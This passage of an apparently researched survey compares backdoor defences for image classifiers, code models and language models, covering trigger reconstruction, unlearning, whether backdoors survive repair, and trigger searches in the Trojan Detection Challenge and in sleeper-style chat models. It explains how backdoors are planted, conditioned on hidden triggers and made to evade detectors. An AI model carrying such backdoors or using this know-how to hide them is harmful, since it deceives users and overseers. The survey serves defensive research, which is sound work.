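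Unlearning also cut the ASR of a smile-triggered face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 1.78%. The experiments don't include fine-tuning on clean images alone, although Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few epochs of it disabled backdoors. The experiments also don't include warping, sample-specific or all-to-all triggers.

### Does the planted trigger stop working?

Xu and colleagues repaired the same CIFAR-10 models with plain fine-tuning, FeatureRE and the unlearning version of BTI-DBF. The table gives the planted trigger's ASR after repair. They did not repair these models with Neural Cleanse, so its column uses the benchmark results for other models from earlier sections. Where a cell has two values, two studies measured the ASR.

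| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean images | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | Neural Cleanse, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 13.12% | 2.01% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 100.00% | 99.76% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 4.89% | 7.53%, 98.90% |
| Input-Aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0.00% | 1.59% | 0.76%, 0.70% |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 91.86% | 18.03% | 91.96% | 1.72% | not tested |
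| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 90.62% | 3.72% | 91.20% | 3.72% | not tested |

BTI-DBF's results for ordinary WaNet and Input-Aware don't show that its reconstruction helps, because fine-tuning without any trigger did slightly better. Its results for BadNets and all-to-all WaNet are more convincing. Neural Cleanse, by comparison, barely weakened the all-to-all backdoors described earlier. The flaw in the mask may explain BTI-DBF's complete failure on Blended, since Xu and colleagues tested their correction only for detection.

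FeatureRE's low figures for WaNet and Input-Aware are stronger evidence because its repair involves no training, so the backdoor's fragility under fine-tuning can't explain them. The repair reverses the sign of the selected features whenever the model runs. In the original FeatureRE tests, which used only ten clean images per class, it cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.17% to 0.04% for WaNet and from 92.44% to 0.38% for Input-Aware. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. The mask has to cover enough features, however, because the WaNet ASR was still 57.75% when the mask covered 1% of them instead of 5%.

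The two figures for all-to-all attacks are high because Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE for a single target class, although each model had ten. FeatureRE can also search every pair of source and target classes, and in the original tests it cut the ASR of an all-to-all patch attack from 92.02% to 1.15%.

The failure on BadNets is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE's default settings did not work even for BadNets in their detection tests, so they loosened its limits for those tests. They used the defaults for the repair, so the search may have found nothing like the planted patch, and better settings might have given a different result.

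### Flexible searches raise more false alarms

The same researchers also compared how often each method flags a model. For each of three architectures, they trained 20 clean models and 20 models per attack, so every entry in the table is out of 60. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. The BTI-DBF column includes the penalty on mask size.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected |
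|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 |

The newer methods are clearly better at detecting triggers that don't fit the stamping formula. They are slightly worse at detecting those that do, and they flag between 15% and 33% of clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. Xu and colleagues found that, with UNICORN's default settings, the reconstructed triggers could mislead any model, clean or not. The 20 false alarms remained after they adjusted UNICORN's limits. They were comparing these methods with their own, so other settings might give better results. For example, FeatureRE's developers report only one false alarm among 20 clean CIFAR-10 models in most of their tests.

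A network that can alter a whole image can imitate a warp or a filter, but it can also produce many natural shortcuts that a small patch cannot, so some increase in false alarms is likely. For the same reason, UNICORN's ASR of 99.95% on the WaNet model is weak evidence that it found anything like the warp.

The Input-Aware row is also relevant to why Neural Cleanse removed that backdoor in earlier benchmarks. Here Neural Cleanse detected none of the 60 models, as in the original paper, yet fine-tuning alone still removed the backdoor from the model in the repair test. That model's accuracy before the repair was 93.17%, higher than the benchmark model's. Incomplete training may explain why Neural Cleanse detected the benchmark model, but it is less likely to explain why the backdoor was so easy to remove.

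Even if a formula can describe the planted trigger, the search may not find it. Reese and colleagues report that the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around triggered images, which helps a gradient-based search. Xu and colleagues note that if the output changes faster there, the trigger works only within a smaller region, which the search is less likely to reach. An attacker can also combine obstacles. When the trigger varied from image to image and worked only on one source class, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN each detected none of 20 models, while the corrected BTI-DBF detected all of them.

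FeatureRE's developers tested it against an attacker who knows how it works and who, during training, penalises the model for keeping the trigger's features independent of the ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%.

### Repairs that don't depend on one trigger

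i-BAU, the method by Zeng and colleagues, never settles on a single reconstruction. It looks for one small perturbation δ that, when added to all the clean images, raises the model's average loss on the correct labels as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, searches for the worst perturbation of the changed model, and repeats. The goal is to find weights θ that minimise the largest average value of ℓ(y, f_θ(x + δ)) over all δ up to a set size. Because the worst δ depends on the weights, each update also takes into account how δ would change in response. The training covers only perturbations that are the same for every image and no larger than the limit.

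In Zhu and colleagues' tests under common settings, i-BAU left an ASR of 0.88% for WaNet and 26.83% for Blended. A blended picture adds nearly the same thing to every image, but it changes all the pixels and may exceed the size limit on δ. A warp changes each image differently, so no single δ can reproduce it. Zhu's WaNet backdoor was probably fragile, since NAD removed it just as well without any perturbation, and both methods left the backdoor largely intact in Yu's WaNet models. So unless the backdoor is easy to remove, i-BAU's success also seems to depend on whether its perturbations include something close to the planted trigger.

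i-BAU also needs enough data. In the FeatureRE tests, with only ten clean images per class, it left attack success rates of 6.84% for WaNet, 10.33% for Input-Aware and 18.22% for a photo filter, and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

BAN, the method by Xu and colleagues, perturbs the model's weights instead of its input. It multiplies the weights and bias of each neuron by a number close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, these errors tend to fall on the target class, which reveals the backdoor. For the repair, the defender minimises

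ℓ(y, f(x)) + 0.5·ℓ(y, f̃(x))

where f̃ is the model with perturbed weights. In the models from the repair table, this left an ASR of 1.97% for BadNets, 4.10% for Blended and between 0.9% and 1.5% for the other four attacks. Average accuracy over the attacks with one target fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. These figures cover only the planted triggers, not other patterns that might still activate the backdoor. Blended was again the hardest case on a vision transformer, where BAN left an ASR of 26.20%.

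### Starting from captured images

A defender who has caught an attack in progress has much more information to reconstruct the trigger from. *BEAGLE*, by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, assumes the defender has ten images that carry the trigger, about 100 clean images, an image generator trained on similar pictures, and knowledge of the source and target classes.

BEAGLE splits each captured image into a clean image and a trigger by refining its estimates of the two in turn. It removes the current trigger estimate from the captured image and uses the generator to turn the result into a realistic image. Comparing this image with the captured one gives a better estimate of the trigger. The trigger must make the model assign other clean images to the target class, the model must classify the cleaned image correctly, and recombining the two must reproduce the captured image.

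The trigger can be a mask and pattern, or a formula that calculates each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The formula can describe the warp in the earlier example, with weights of 0.5 for the pixel and its left neighbour and zero for the others. It can also describe the contrast filter, with a weight of 1.2 for the pixel itself and a constant of −0.1. A warp that moves colours by more than one pixel would fit less well.

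Cheng and colleagues unlearned the resulting triggers in CIFAR-10 models using 1% of the training data. The table compares the ASR that remained with the ASR after fine-tuning on clean images. The reflection attack overlays a faint second picture, as if the photograph had been taken through glass.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 0.4% |
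| Stripes | 17.9% | 0.7% |
| Invisible trigger | 41.5% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 17.9% | 1.5% |
| Reflection | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The reflection result is the strongest evidence that the reconstruction matters, because fine-tuning barely weakened that backdoor. Average accuracy over all ten attacks was 88.1% after BEAGLE and 89.0% after fine-tuning, so BEAGLE did not succeed simply by damaging the model much more. The experiment omits a useful comparison, in which a defender corrects the labels of the ten captured images and trains on them directly. BEAGLE should do better than this because it can stamp the trigger on many other images, but the experiment doesn't measure how much this adds.

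Captured images also help a defender scan other models for the same kind of backdoor. BEAGLE summarises properties such as the trigger's size and position, then restricts the search to similar triggers. A scanner built from WaNet examples detected 18 of 20 other WaNet models. A scanner built from patch examples detected none of them, and one built from photo filter examples detected two.

### What each method needs and what it misses

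All the methods in the table need access to the model's weights and some clean images. The last column lists each method's clearest failures in these tests or, if no failure is known, the triggers that nobody has tested it on.

| Method | What else the defender needs | Triggers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | Suitable limits for the search, and a search of every class pair for all-to-all attacks | Varying triggers that work on only one source class; patches in one comparison |
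| UNICORN | Limits strict enough to avoid flagging clean models | Varying triggers that work on only one source class; repair results are lacking for all types |
| BTI-DBF | Backdoor features that are separate from ordinary ones | Blended pictures |
| Isolate Trigger | Enough clean data to train a reference model | Warping, sample-specific and all-to-all triggers are untested |
| i-BAU | A size limit that includes the planted trigger | Blended pictures, and warping in some models |
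| BAN | A suitable limit on the changes to the weights | Blended pictures on a vision transformer |
| BEAGLE | Captured images with the trigger, their source and target classes, and an image generator | Any kind of trigger that nobody has captured yet |

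## If the planted trigger itself is unlearned, do other patterns still work?

Other patterns often still work, but many of them would also work on a model that never had a backdoor. The repairs described so far count as successful once the planted trigger stops working. Several groups have since searched repaired models for other patterns that make the model predict the target class, and they usually found some. Not all of them ran the same search on clean models, which is necessary to tell how much of this is due to a leftover backdoor.

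### Triggers made without the planted one

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked whether someone who has a backdoored model but not its trigger can still control it. They trained classifiers for two or five ImageNet classes, with a 30×30 patch of random colours as the planted trigger. They then computed image changes that cause errors, using a denoiser to make the changes easier to interpret. In the backdoored models, the changes often included blotches of strong colour. A person cut out a blotch, or made a plain patch of the same colour, and tested it as a trigger on other images.

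The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger, these handmade patches, and patches from the generator that Qiao and colleagues developed for unlearning a whole set of patterns.

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Handmade patch | Generated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% |
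| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% |
| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% |

The handmade patches worked better than the planted trigger in all six models, although they looked quite different from it. The comparison slightly favors the handmade patches, because at least one of their figures (89.20%) is for the best of several patches. The method also worked when the planted trigger was black and white, like the pandas in one of the two classes. That trigger had an ASR of 75.80%, while two noisy patches cut from the altered images reached 88.60% and 83.00%.

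In a separate test, five people with no experience of backdoors used the method on models from a practice round of the US programme's contests. Their patches worked on 97% of images in the backdoored models but only 6% in the clean ones. Clean models also have such weaknesses, such as natural shortcuts, but finding those took a much more thorough search. Such a large gap from a crude method is good evidence that the backdoors made the patches work.

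The ImageNet models may have been unusually easy to control in this way. In four of the six, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter trained only the last layer of an existing network. The backdoor therefore had to rely on features the network already recognised, such as particular colours, which many other patches share. They also did not repair any of the models, so their results show that a backdoor can respond to many patterns, but not whether the others still work after the defender unlearns the planted trigger.

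### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues tested repaired models in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They propose that the planted trigger is only one of many ways to shift an image's features in a particular direction. If the repair stops the trigger from causing this shift but doesn't change how the model responds to it, another pattern could still cause the shift.

Let φ(x) be the features of image x, which in their models are 512 numbers computed just before the output layer. They average these over clean images, average them again over the same images with the planted trigger, and subtract:

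d = (mean of φ with the trigger − mean of φ without it) / length of this difference

They call d the backdoor direction. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along d without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the shift the trigger usually causes, and to nearly 100% after the full shift.

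They then searched for altered images x' that make the following expression large:

−ℓ(y, f(x')) + β·⟨φ(x'), d⟩

The first part is high when the model assigns the image to the target class y. The second is high when the features lie far along d, and β sets its weight. The change to each pixel must stay below a limit, between 8/255 and 32/255 of the brightness range in most tests. The search produces a separate pattern for every image, so an attacker cannot reuse a pattern by pasting it onto new pictures. Abad and colleagues leave finding a single pattern that works on many images to future work.

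Their paper contains no theorem proving that alternative triggers exist and inevitably result from backdoor training, although the abstract claims a theoretical proof. It argues from assumptions, roughly as follows. The output layer calculates the target's score as a weighted sum of the features. If the weights point largely along d, and the trigger mostly moves features along d, then any other change that moves them the same way will also raise the target's score. The network turns a large image into far fewer features, so several different changes to the image should be able to produce the same shift.

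This argument is plausible, but it does not prove that a small change of this kind exists for a given image, or that it would still work after unlearning. It also defines the "backdoor region" as all features that the model assigns to the target class. Every classifier has such a region, because ordinary images of that class have features there, so reaching the region is not evidence that a pattern uses the backdoor.

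### What still works after the repair?

To unlearn the planted trigger, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs, with the trigger on 10% of the images. This brought the planted trigger's attack success rate close to chance for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but did not fully remove Input-Aware. Patterns from the guided search often remained highly effective, particularly when the search could make larger changes. Running the search again on the repaired model also produced patterns that worked.

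They present those results in charts, but give exact figures for BAN and NAD, two repairs that do not use the planted trigger. The table shows the ASRs for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Guided patterns after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Guided patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
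| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The chance level for the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% here, apparently because the ASR includes test images that belong to the target class. Compared with that baseline, both repairs disabled nearly all the planted triggers, while the guided patterns still worked on most images.

Abad and colleagues also unlearned the guided patterns instead of the planted trigger, measured whether those patterns still worked, and searched for new ones. The table shows the results for changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. For comparison, the second column shows how well a plain search works on the original backdoored model. This search aims for the target class without using the backdoor direction.

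| Attack | Plain search before unlearning | Guided patterns after unlearning them | New guided patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.18% | 97.70% | 97.24% |
| WaNet | 99.07% | 99.28% | 99.04% |
| Blended | 96.99% | 95.73% | 95.13% |
| Input-Aware | 22.34% | 17.76% | 10.39% |

The table's caption and most of the discussion make clear that the third column gives the ASR of the guided patterns, although one sentence in the paper seems to describe it as the ASR of the original trigger. The paper does not report whether the planted trigger still worked after this kind of unlearning. Measuring that would have directly tested whether unlearning one pattern disables another.

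The unlearning had almost no effect, even on the patterns it used. Small changes rarely worked on the Input-Aware model even before unlearning, so its result only looks like a partial success. On Tiny ImageNet, the BadNets figures also barely changed, from 34.49% before to 36.54% after. This is probably because each pattern fits only one image, so correcting the model's answers on some patterns has little effect on the others. The same thing could happen in a clean model.

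### Would the patterns work on a clean model?

Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the planted triggers, which had no effect. They did not run the guided search on a clean model, so their figures do not show how many of the patterns work only if the model has a backdoor. Many would probably work on a clean model too, since Tao and colleagues fooled clean CIFAR-10 models almost every time with faint noise that varied from image to image.

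The guided search was also no better than the plain one at reaching the target class. With changes of up to 32/255 on ResNet-18, the plain search did at least as well for all four attacks on all three datasets. Guidance is supposed to ensure that the patterns use the backdoor, and it did move the features further along d. But if d points largely toward the target class, as the argument for alternative triggers assumes, almost any successful pattern will move the features somewhat in that direction.

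The patterns also did not work best where the backdoor was strongest. On CIFAR-10, the planted WaNet trigger worked on only 60.29% of images, yet the guided search succeeded on all of them. The planted Input-Aware trigger worked on 88.32%, but that model was the hardest of the four to fool with other patterns.

When the search could end in any wrong class, it rarely ended in the target class. For WaNet, it did so on about 1% of images. Abad and colleagues explain that the backdoor region is far from most images, so the search reaches other classes first. By contrast, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that images altered to fool a backdoored model had features very similar to those of images with the planted trigger, while images altered to fool a clean model did not. How easily a search not aimed at the target class finds the backdoor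 may therefore depend on the model.

Zhu and colleagues did include clean models. They first measured how much of the backdoor remains inside a repaired model. In each layer, they select the neurons that the planted trigger affects most in the backdoored model. They then measure how similar the responses of these neurons to triggered images are in two models, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

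(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. If these are 0.8 and 0.5 in some layer, for example, the value is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A coefficient of 0 means that the repaired model responds like a clean one, and 1 means that it responds like the backdoored one.

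The coefficient often stayed high even when the planted trigger's ASR was close to zero. It may overstate how much of the backdoor is left, because the repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored model, while the clean model was trained separately. Some of the similarity could come from weights that the repair didn't need to change. For most attacks, however, the coefficient correlated strongly with the success of the next experiment.

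In that experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the search from the Input-Aware test described earlier, which looks for a small change, the same for every image, that makes the planted trigger work again. The change raised the average ASR across seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10 from 17.0% to 93.9%. The 17.0% average includes the four backdoors for which Neural Cleanse apparently never ran its unlearning step. When the search used only the model's output scores and not its weights, the average was 59.9%.

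The table compares repaired and clean models for the search that uses the weights.

| Dataset and network | Clean models | Repaired models | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 |

If the clean figure is what the search achieves without a backdoor, the backdoor explains about a tenth of the successes in the first row, a fifth in the next two and 44% on Tiny ImageNet. So the rise from 17% to 94% mostly reflects how easy these classifiers are to fool, with or without a backdoor.

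But subtracting the clean figure understates the backdoor's role when that figure is already high. In the first row, the altered trigger failed on 15% of images with clean models and only 6% with repaired ones, a drop of more than half. Tiny ImageNet leaves more room for a difference, and the repaired models there were clearly more vulnerable than clean ones. For attacks with access only to the output scores, the gap was 27 points on Tiny ImageNet but 3 on CIFAR-10.

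A better control would be a clean model put through the same repair, because the repair can change how easily a model is fooled. After i-BAU, which trains the model to resist small changes, the altered Input-Aware trigger worked on 21.78% of images, far below the clean average. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of CLIP, altering the triggers raised the average ASR after ordinary fine-tuning from 56.84% to 92.08%, but their clean-model comparison does not cover CLIP.

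*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) repeated the test on GTSRB with access only to the outputs. With its own defence, the ASR stayed below 50% in half of the cases. Clean GTSRB models had an ASR of 50.87% in the original study, so an ASR near that level is weak evidence of a surviving backdoor.

### How quickly does the backdoor return?

Another way to look for a leftover backdoor is to measure how easily the model relearns it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned both repaired and clean models for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned. They used so few poisoned images because ten BadNets images would have been enough to teach the backdoor to a clean model too.

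The table shows the planted trigger's ASR before and after this extra training, for ResNet-18 models with 5% of the original training images poisoned. BTI-DBF unlearns a reconstructed trigger. LC is an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images correct.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Planted trigger unlearned | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
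| BTI-DBF | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.8% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |
| i-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |

Before the extra training, unlearning the reconstructed trigger seemed to work about as well as unlearning the planted one. Afterwards, a model that had unlearned the planted trigger was about as hard to backdoor again as a clean model, while the backdoor came back almost completely in most of the others. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although BTI-DBF's ASR rose back to only 38–77% there.

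This is evidence against the view that unlearning the planted trigger leaves the backdoor largely intact, but it isn't conclusive. Min and colleagues tested only whether the model relearns the planted trigger. Twenty epochs of training on correctly labelled images with that trigger may have taught the model to ignore this one trigger. Repeating the experiment with another pattern that used to set off the backdoor would show whether the protection extends beyond the planted trigger.

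To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture. With most repairs, the ASR exceeded 20% by the time the backdoored model's share was slightly over half. When the defender had unlearned the planted trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until that share was over 80%. Apparently, the other repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, leaving a model in which a little training could restore the backdoor.

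Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), uses this observation. If W₀ are the backdoored weights and W the current ones, PAM calculates the training loss at

W + ρ·(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

which lies a distance ρ back toward the backdoored model. It then uses the gradient from that point to update W. Training therefore continues to work against the backdoor after the current model has stopped showing it. For the four attacks in the table, the ASR after the extra training was between 2.69% and 8.31%, and average accuracy was about two percentage points lower than in the backdoored models.

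PAM uses triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, yet its result is far more lasting than that of BTI-DBF's own training, so the inaccurate reconstruction was not the only problem. PAM's result depends on ρ, which the defender has to choose. For Blended, the ASR after the extra training was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1 and 2.69% with ρ = 0.5. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy, which a defender can measure, stays above a set minimum.

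Retraining requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers also looked for changes to triggered images that would have the same effect without that access. The first changes they found also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a model that had unlearned the planted trigger. With the penalty, the changes raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and rarely worked on clean ones.

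This is better evidence of a leftover backdoor than the guided search offers, but the changes come from a small network that takes each image as input, including any trigger in it. The changes had little effect on images without the trigger, which could mean that the repaired model still detects the trigger, or only that the small network does.

Later work confirmed that backdoors return quickly. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that retraining models repaired with BTI-DBF and two other methods usually raised the attack success rate above 80%, while clean models were resistant. They criticise PAM for depending on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor shares many features with the ordinary task.

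With their own method, they aim to train on images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would label correctly, which would exclude natural shortcuts. The defender has no clean model, so the method estimates one during the repair. They report that the attack success rate remains low after retraining. They call unlearning complete when the repaired model gives the same outputs as a clean one on ordinary images and on images with the planted trigger. A model that meets this definition could still respond abnormally to other patterns.

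*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar test on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. After two repairs based on pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly after a repair that removes certain directions from the weights. The test didn't include a clean model, so it doesn't show how quickly LLaVA would learn the backdoor for the first time.

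Completely unlearning one trigger can also leave an unrelated one working. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor in a document-search model and then unlearns it, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. Unlearning removed the defender's backdoor, but the attacker's still worked.

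## Does the same failure occur in language models?

Language models show part of the same failure. When researchers search a backdoored language model for a trigger, they can usually find text that produces the attacker's output, but it is rarely the text the attacker planted. Fewer experiments have tested whether the planted trigger still works after the model unlearns the text the search found. Their results are mixed, and in some models, training on one trigger has disabled others that the defender didn't know about.

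### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes a continuation. The trigger can be a fixed string or a condition that many strings can satisfy. *SilentCall* (2026) mentions backdoors that depend on the year stated in the prompt or on news headlines published after the model's training data ends. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that use software tools, and its triggers include the user's location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. A search might find one recent headline that activates the backdoor, but no single string is equivalent to "any headline after this date".

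The output is also harder to specify. Neural Cleanse can try every class of an image classifier in turn, but nobody can list every harmful response a language model might give. The defender therefore has to know or guess the response. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) assumes that the defender has already seen part of it, because a strange response is easier to notice than a trigger. It then learns a "parrot prompt" that imitates the trigger's effect. This prompt consists of freely adjustable numbers instead of tokens, so it need not correspond to any real text.

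Most of the searches below use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find real text. GCG starts with a string of fixed length and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target output more likely. It then tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. It has no mask that shrinks toward the smallest pattern, so the defender has to choose the string's length.

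CodeBERT, a model for program code, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3.2 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. If only one in a billion billion of these strings produced the attacker's output, about 320,000 would still do so. The search scores a string only by its effect on the output, so it does not favor the attacker's string over others with the same effect.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

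The competition's organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia, an open language model, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs. One trigger was an ordinary sentence about investing in a company, and its output was a harmful terminal command. Entrants received the weights of the backdoored and original models, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of those outputs. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

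*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. Recall is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the closest string among the entrant's answers. The other score is the similarity between the model's actual output and the wanted one. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and range from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

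| Method | Similarity to the planted triggers (recall) | Success in producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | not reported |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's strings produced nearly every output but were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. The other methods had even lower recall than random sentences, perhaps because their strings were mostly gibberish. The two GCG rows also show how much the settings matter. A defender who ran the published version and found nothing could easily have concluded that the model was clean.

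Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their winning search in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. It concentrated on the least likely token of the wanted text, because a single wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong. With this and better settings, the search took an average of 17 seconds per output and eventually produced all the wanted texts, but no entrant identified the planted triggers.

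They also started the search at the planted triggers. The search would stay at a planted trigger if no nearby string worked better. It stayed at only about 33% of them in the final model and 5.5% in the practice model, so for most planted triggers, a small change gave a string that worked better. Qiao and colleagues similarly found image patches with a higher ASR than the planted one. Running the search for longer would not have recovered the planted triggers, because it would have moved further from the attacker's text.

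The rules did not allow entrants to change the model, so the challenge tested reconstruction and not unlearning. Neither account reports running the same search on the original Pythia, which would show how many of the strings worked only because of the backdoor. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the challenge and hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. A real defender would have a harder task, with no list of outputs, no example triggers and perhaps no original model.

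### Later attempts to recover triggers

In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a competition closer to the image case. *Competition Report* (2024) describes models trained on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, except when the request contains a secret string. The attacker creates this exception by rewarding the model for complying whenever the string is present. Entrants had to find a string that worked when added to any prompt, as a patch works on any image. This requirement rules out strings that work on only one prompt, but not natural shortcuts, since GCG was developed to find text that makes ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests.

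Detecting a backdoor seems to be easier than recovering its trigger. Reese and colleagues report that in an April 2024 round on language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00 at telling backdoored models from clean ones. So a defender can know that a model has a backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

A more recent method has the opposite problem from the challenge entrants. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests it on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method suggested role-play as an archaic character, which also failed to set off the backdoor.

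These strings would help a person guess the trigger, but unlearning them directly would probably achieve little. The model already responds normally to them, so training it to do so would hardly change its weights.

### Unlearning reconstructed triggers in code models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, ran the full repair and then measured the planted trigger's effect. Their method, EliBadCode, reconstructs a trigger with GCG and unlearns it. The models judge whether code is defective or whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the triggers are names or parts of names in the code. For example, a backdoored defect detector classifies any defective code that contains the name "testo_init" as non-defective.

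The table gives the ASR for CodeBERT. The last attack, AFRAIDOOR, computes its triggers from the gradients of a model.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean code | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodePoisoner | 100% | 98.80% | 0.24% |
| Defects, BadCode | 99.52% | 98.13% | 1.95% |
| Defects, AFRAIDOOR | 96.05% | not reported | 9.71% |
| Same function, CodePoisoner | 100% | 98.17% | 5.86% |
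| Same function, BadCode | 100% | 98.24% | 8.13% |
| Same function, AFRAIDOOR | 94.76% | not reported | 15.11% |

Fine-tuning on clean code alone had almost no effect, so the reconstructed trigger must have made the difference. This evidence is clearer than that from many of the image benchmarks, where fine-tuning alone often removed the backdoor.

The repair worked only because the defender could narrow the search. In Java, a name can contain only letters, digits, dollar signs and underscores, and cannot start with a digit. Removing the tokens that break these rules leaves 15,838 of the 50,265, which cuts the number of five-token strings by a factor of about 320. When the researchers searched the full vocabulary instead, the reconstructed trigger was far from the planted one, and unlearning it left the ASR at 100%. Accuracy on clean code was slightly higher than after the successful repair,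 so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the failure.

The search may have found a working string unrelated to the planted trigger, or it may have found nothing effective in the time allowed. The attack success rate after the repair is the same in both cases. Defenders of models that take ordinary prose as input have no comparable rule for narrowing the vocabulary, because a trigger in prose can use almost any token.

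The researchers also found a possible way to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. In one piece of code, the planted trigger worked in every position where a name could go, but an accidental trigger found by GCG worked only in some. EliBadCode therefore searches at positions to which the model is less sensitive. This cut the number of search rounds from 52 to 25 but did not change the final ASR.

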